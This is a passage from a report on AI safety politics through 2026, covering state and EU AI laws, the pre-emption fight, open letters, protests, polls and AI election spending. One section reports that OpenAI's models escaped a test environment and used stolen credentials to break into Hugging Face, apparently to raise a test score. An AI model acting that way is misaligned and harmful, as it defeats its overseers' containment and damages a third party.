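Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act, which both houses passed in June 2025. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53. The agreed version keeps the 72-hour deadline but cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bores later became a target of election spending by the AI industry.

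The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI according to its use, for example in hiring or medicine, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many uses. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) urged the European Union that year to include these models in the law. In May 2022 the French government, which was then chairing negotiations among the member states, proposed duties for the models' developers.

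France later tried to weaken those duties. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in calling for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept binding rules. They are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025.

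FLI has a stronger claim to have influenced the early drafts than the final law. France made its proposal when few lobbyists were working on general-purpose models, six months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave every European legislator a reason to think about them. The timing shows only that FLI could have made a difference. Wording copied from one of its papers, or a negotiator's account, would be much stronger evidence.

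### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. Technology companies want a single national standard so that they don't have to follow different rules in each state. Supporters of the state laws fear that Congress will block those laws and replace them with little or nothing.

The companies' first big attempt to block state AI laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). AI safety groups, state officials and children's advocates had all campaigned against the moratorium, and the vote was too lopsided for any one group to claim to have decided it.

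President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

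Political pressure can still stop a state bill when an order cannot. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". Like SB 53, the bill required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The bill may not be why he won, but it evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

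In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

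In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The AI safety groups' main successes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, deal mostly with two of these areas, risk transparency and incident reporting.

On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the federal rules into a floor, which would let states keep stricter laws. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but a single national standard would replace it. A floor is therefore much better for the AI safety groups, but it gives companies little of the uniformity they want.

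The November elections made a federal floor more likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats have not agreed on how to handle AI in the new Congress.

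At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was still arguing against a three-year freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent state rules would hit small businesses hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan had not yet released the full text of her floor proposal, and it was unclear who would decide whether a state's law is stricter than the federal one.

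## Letters, books and protests

Since 2023 the AI safety network has tried to win over the public as well as experts. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to slow down, but rank many other issues higher. Alarm in Congress rose sharply only in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and a researcher had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Congress had passed no law in response by 1 December.

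The open letter from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference was mainly for researchers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, campaigners could address a public that had used the technology. Some had also lost confidence in technical research. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), after two decades of research, announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it no longer expected researchers to solve the alignment problem in time. Only governments could enforce a halt to AI development, and elected governments would need voters' support.

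| Date | Campaign | Organiser | Demand | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000 signatures |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives |
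| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI | An international halt to work towards superintelligence | A bestseller |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | Over 50,000 signatures |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | AI company employees, helped by two nonprofits | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | 1,224 employees within a day |

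### The 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its letter calling for a pause in AI development two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to stop. Vitalik Buterin's gift allowed FLI to pay for such campaigns itself. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed, but some people on the list denied signing, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

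No leading company paused. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down all large training runs, by force if a country would not comply. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act cited the letter when they called for an international summit on AI. Britain held one that November, though Rishi Sunak had his own reasons for wanting it.

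In May, the Center for AI Safety, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement. Unlike the pause letter, it proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies had been asked to stop in the pause letter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address that September. The statement did not commit anyone to action, but it probably made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction without sounding eccentric.

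### A book and a proposed ban

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for readers who know nothing about AI. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose or check what a system ends up wanting. They also argue that if a superintelligence had the wrong goals, humanity would not get a second attempt. They propose a treaty that would ban owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI used money from its donors to promote the book, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Some people who also worry about AI found it unconvincing. William MacAskill, for example, objected that much of the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, and that gradual progress would give researchers time to learn from weaker systems.

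A month later, FLI released its superintelligence statement with more than 800 signatories (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign this one. FLI's accounts combine all its media and outreach spending in one figure, so the cost of the statement is unclear.

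The clearest result of either campaign is a proposed permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced on 3 September 2026 that they would introduce the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the book convinced Casar of the danger. Mowshowitz supports the cause, so Casar's own account would be better evidence. The resignation that alarmed the rest of Congress could not have prompted the announcement, because it came five days later.

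### The protest groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It has chapters in several countries, and Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation. Members write to legislators and hold lawful demonstrations, which usually attract dozens of people. About 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, accusing Google of releasing a model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. Each of the group's main branches probably had a budget in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year up to 2025, which is small by the standards of the network.

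StopAI, founded in the San Francisco area in 2024, is smaller and more radical than PauseAI. It wants a permanent ban, and members have gone to jail for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. One of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025. StopAI's members think the danger justifies peaceful lawbreaking, as injustice did for the civil rights movement. PauseAI forbids lawbreaking, partly because it could frighten the legislators and ordinary voters the group wants to persuade.

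The dispute became more serious in November 2025, when StopAI announced that it had expelled another founder, who by its account had assaulted a member and seemed to have given up on non-violence. OpenAI temporarily locked down its San Francisco offices. Both groups reject violence, but a campaign that tells people everyone may soon die has to take account of the few who will conclude that anything is justified. That helps explain the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rule on violence.

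### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet through an unknown security flaw. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get a better score on the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own testing. METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation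 in August.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

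"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow down together. They wanted the US government to help develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao. By a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Outsiders can't check those names, but employees who worry about their jobs have a reason to withhold them.

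Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Encode says it helped pass an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that regards the sequence of events as orchestrated, notes that Hedley used to work for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It was therefore partly a statement of company policy, so the number of signatures is less surprising than if the employees had defied their managers.

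Soares thought the open letter from frontier lab employees was too soft. He objected that phrases such as "security measures" make the problem sound like one that ordinary engineering can solve, and he wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz, who discusses the objection in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, preferred Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

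### Coxon's resignation

The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found legislators busy with other things. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to coordinate on slowing down.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave up his shares. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

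Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not claim it was fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said current models pose little risk. His estimate is a personal judgement, but it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding of the technology.

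Two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, had announced their resignations by the end of the week. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him. Two days later President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

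### The response in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action after Coxon's posts. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Some Democrats were also unmoved, including the senior Democrat on one committee, who said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

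Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify themselves. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). A ban on any system that can deceive people could cover some existing models, depending on how the department defined deception.

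A Senate subcommittee soon held a hearing on rogue AI, with witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself, according to an enthusiastic account that Mowshowitz republished.

After the elections, senators and representatives argued about who should write the rules. Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a special committee on AI and acknowledged a "perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming committee chairs lobbied against a similar plan to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, Lau and colleagues report. More than two dozen representatives from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will help write bills and respond to incidents. The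 Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, although Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January.

### Halt or cooperate

MIRI, PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Other groups, including METR, Redwood Research and Encode, work on tests, safeguards and laws that would make development safer while it continues. Some groups fall in between. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China but declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban, preferring "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

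Advocates of a halt argue that little is known about how to control a system smarter than its makers. Soares says some experts put the chance of disaster at 2% to 20% and others put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he writes, the authorities would close it at once. Advocates also argue that tests and safeguards may do harm as well as good, because they reassure people while the companies build something nobody can control.

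People who work with the companies reply that a firm or country that stops alone only lets less careful rivals take the lead. Casar has heard a version of this objection, since his bill would pause American development while the government was still seeking agreements abroad. It is a good argument against stopping alone, but most advocates of a halt want a treaty. Enforcement is the harder problem, because governments would have to detect secret training runs in other countries, and "Pacing the Frontier" says that the tools for this do not exist yet.

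The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who says that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have achieved nothing, but that six months now could be decisive because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. The same agents also speed up work on more powerful AI, so people who wait for the most useful moment to pause may miss it.

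How much people fear AI does not determine which side they take. Hubinger thinks AI may well kill everyone and still works at Anthropic. Coxon left, but he told NBC that Congress should let the companies regulate themselves for now while it develops longer-term rules, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. He believed their leaders really wanted to slow down. Advocates of a halt trust voluntary restraint much less, and Casar argues that no other industry may set its own limits based on how much risk it will tolerate.

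### What the public wants

Americans have favoured slowing AI in every major poll on the question since 2023, but the size of the majority depends on the wording.

| Pollster and date | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after reading that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one | 69% in favour, 13% against |
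| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | A similar pause, with more balanced wording | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| FLI, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% chose "never" or "not until it is proven safe and controllable" |
| David Shor, September 2026 | How likely AI is to threaten humanity's survival | 64% said very or somewhat likely |

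YouGov mentioned only the people who wanted a pause when it introduced its question, which probably explains much of the 18-point gap between the first two results. FLI's figure combines people who want superhuman AI one day with people who never want it, and FLI was about to launch a campaign on the subject. The Gallup result is harder to dismiss because Gallup mentioned slower development as a drawback in its question. Shor, a Democratic pollster, also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after respondents had heard about the risk from China.

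It is less clear whether people care about AI enough to vote on it. When Shor asked how important different issues were in September 2026, AI came 22nd out of 39, even after rising as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It was roughly level with crime, which politicians take seriously, so 22nd is not as low as it sounds. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash in the November elections, but he is an advocate. The exit poll often cited as evidence of AI's importance asked about AI and data centres together, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) shows, and many voters object to data centres because of the effect on electricity bills.

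The best evidence on whether campaigns change opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023, then stayed at 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Both 2023 letters appeared in the months when ChatGPT was becoming popular, so the letters or ChatGPT could have caused the rise. The share did not rise again during two more years of campaigning. Gallup had also measured most of the later support for slowing AI in spring 2025, before the book and the superintelligence statement.

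The events of 2026 seem to have had more effect than the earlier campaigns, at least on how much people cared. Coxon's resignation is hard to classify, because he timed and publicised it as a campaigner would, but the breach at Hugging Face had made his warning much easier to believe. The earlier campaigns may have mattered most by giving politicians people to consult once they were worried. Soares told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get legislators' attention. When he went to Washington in September to meet one representative, about six came, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

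## Election money in 2026

Two rival networks spent heavily on the American elections of 2026. Public First wants stricter regulation of AI, while Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. The candidate who received the most help from Public First lost his primary, and Leading the Future was on the losing side of the general election race on which it spent the most. Voters had become much more worried about AI by November, but there is little evidence that either network's advertising decided many seats.

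### How the money moved

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a super PAC, so it must report its donors. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. By 14 October 2026 Leading the Future had sent $47 million to other committees and reported no direct spending on candidates, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding these transfers to the other committees' spending would count the same dollars twice.

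The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* reports that in autumn 2026 the nonprofit spent at least $2.5 million on television advertising in Ohio that praised data centres but did not endorse a candidate.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Their network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Public First, which is nonpartisan; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values, for Republicans.

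A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 and campaigns against candidates backed by the AI industry. It spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and a similar sum against Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Both candidates lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting the woman who beat Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

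Reported totals for Leading the Future's fundraising differ by about $50 million, probably because some sources count one gift twice, under both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Truthdig's total of $125.8 million includes $50 million from the firm, $25 million from each founder, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The official summary cited by Libnanews shows $76 million up to 14 October. Donations later that month probably don't explain the difference, because another $50 million would have left the network with much more than the roughly $20 million it had at the end.

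Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed, so some of it may not have been received.

### Spending and results

The table combines counts from several sources because none covers everything. The Bloomberg report supplies the totals and the results. The details come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal filings for The Intercept; *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which gives more of Sledge's figures; and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

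| | Public First | Leading the Future | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Over $63M, by its own count | At least $54M | NDTV Profit |
| Primaries | About $23M | $27.4M | UA.News for Leading the Future; the rest of Sledge's $50.7M total for Public First |
| General election, to 26 October | $1.1M | $7.4M | Bot Mutiny |
| Bores primary | About $15M for him | Over $8.1M against him | Stan |
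| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | NDTV Profit |

Leading the Future will therefore finish with between 41 and 43 wins. One of the uncalled races was for a Senate seat in Mississippi. The spending totals may rise, since the committees' post-election reports were not due until 3 December.

The first row does not show that Public First outspent its rival on candidates. The two totals add up to $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that all AI super PACs together spent only $79 million on House and Senate races. The tracker counts only spending for or against candidates, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. Public First's own figure is also far above the $24 million or so in the table's second and third rows. Some of the difference may be late spending, and some may be advertising about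 AI policy that does not count as election spending.

These federal figures also leave out more than $20 million that AI companies, mostly Meta and Google, had put into state races by August, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). AI groups were still not the year's biggest spenders. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

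### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group released its first two candidate advertisements in December 2025, one against Bores and one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the Gober advertisement did not mention AI directly. It called him a "Trump conservative" and discussed investment in American technology and competition with China.

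Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending by the two networks on the race, and Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest total.

Public First spent almost twice as much on the losing side as Leading the Future spent on the race, so Leading the Future's money can hardly explain the result. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress. According to Rogelberg, Lasher told both camps to get lost.

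The attack could still have worked as a warning to other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks that was its purpose, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But it also helped the other side raise money. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

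Leading the Future then lost some of its donors. OpenAI employees objected strongly to its part in the race, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%. These rates don't show which group was more effective, because they depend partly on which candidates each group chose to support. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect about 38 wins even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

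Bot Mutiny reports that only 31% of the money Leading the Future had spent on general election races by 26 October went to competitive ones, and that it had spent in competitive races only because of one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina. Graham was a Republican senator in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. By Stan's count, $4.8 million was spent on her by American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future's network. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending at over $4.1 million.

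Despite nearly $5 million in AI money spent to support her, Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The result does not prove that the money hurt Graham, because Andrews also campaigned for protecting children online and Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. American Mission also spent over $500,000 on each of two Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

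The Democratic wave makes Public First's results hard to interpret too. By mid-2026, three-quarters of its spending on candidates had supported Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Many of them would have gained from the national mood anyway, and several of the Republicans it supported lost.

Public First's most useful wins for AI policy were probably the House victories of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote AI laws in their states. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Rutinel made his work on AI central to his campaign. Both men already supported regulating AI, so the money mattered only if it helped them win.

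Advertising probably has more effect in close primaries, where voters cannot choose between candidates by party. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, beat a progressive challenger in March with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee. NDTV Profit says she won narrowly, in which case the money could plausibly have been decisive, but Miller and colleagues say she "sailed" to victory.

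Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, has called for federal guardrails. But Leading the Future needs less from Congress than Public First does. A bill must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so a few well-placed allies may be enough to stop or weaken it.

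### Hidden donors and hidden suppliers

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but ruled out any use of the money to influence federal elections. Many news outlets assumed that it would pay for election advertising. Neither organisation disclosed the restriction publicly until a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Until then, Public First looked better able to match Leading the Future's spending than it was.

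The restriction also showed how much of the election money was anonymous. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by the spring, and Anthropic was its only publicly known donor. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concludes that this money came from other donors, whom the group would not name. Withholding donors' names is legal and common, but awkward for a group whose top policy issue is "Accountability and Transparency".

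The anonymous sum probably grew to several times $5.5 million, since the network spent about $15 million on Bores alone. Super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but they report their donors less often. In mid-2026, Citation Needed's tracker showed that the three super PACs had spent $20.8 million but reported only $9.2 million of income. Voters therefore saw advertisements before any filing showed who had paid for them, and a later filing that listed only Public First Action would have told them little more.

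Some donors gave to the super PACs directly, which made their names public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic; Peter Lofgren, a researcher there; and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Sledge also lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as having given $1 million to the network.

Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the group's $80 million came from the company, but that total dates from June, before the second gift. With the July gift included, Anthropic has given $40 million of at least $100 million, or at most 40%.

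Money with such a restriction can still help a group's election work. If Anthropic pays for salaries, polling and policy advertising, other donors' money is free for campaigns. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must also keep election work below about half of its spending, so each dollar that Public First Action spends on education lets it spend almost another dollar on candidates. Education can also closely resemble election work. In one advertisement, the group told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. It did not tell them how to vote, so the advertisement may not count as election work.

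Leading the Future is more open about its donors, except those who give to Build American AI, but it faces a complaint about where its money goes. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, asked the Federal Election Commission to act against Think Big and American Mission. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big reported that 96.8% of its spending went to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission reported that 94.4% went to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) found that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses.

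The Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies were too new to have provided so many services themselves. It believes they were paying established firms that wanted to hide their work for the network, and that the law requires the super PACs to name those firms. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. By late October, payments to the two companies had reached $38.7 million, according to Bot Mutiny. The commission could not act on the complaint because it had too few members for a quorum.

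Public First's secrecy is a more serious problem for voters than Leading the Future's, because it hides who is trying to influence an election rather than which firm made the advertisements. Only Leading the Future's secrecy is the subject of a legal complaint, though.

### Could more safety money backfire?

Many Anthropic employees will be able to sell their shares in time for the next presidential campaign. In *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht says he wants some of this money to go into politics. But he fears it will do harm if it all passes through a few organisations, because large, visible spending from one source gives opponents something to attack. He says the industry's spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

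Leicht also worries that the main groups have committed to a single strategy. He thought the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which includes a freeze on state laws, deserved serious attention. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the freeze to school shootings and did not discuss the draft's safety rules. Leicht worries that the advertisements will discourage other legislators from proposing compromises. He wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that would accept such a deal and some that can appeal to Republicans.

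As Leicht acknowledges, the groups chose their strategy because they expected public concern to rise and Congress to make better offers. Trahan's later proposal for a federal floor suggests they were right. But a bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature, which supports Leicht's case for groups that Republicans trust.

There is already some sign of a backlash against AI money in elections. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's political money as parts of one problem and counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. About three-quarters of likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate supported by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and people are poor judges of what will change their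 votes, but Public First cannot assume that voters will distinguish its committees from the industry's.

In November, the Democratic Party presented a rule responding to outside money in general. It requires presidential candidates who want to join the party's 2028 primary debates to promise to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups, including ones that help them. Libnanews points out that the party cannot stop the advertisements and that the rule does not cover those only about policy. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action can already pay for such policy advertisements.

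## Money, shares and people shared with AI companies

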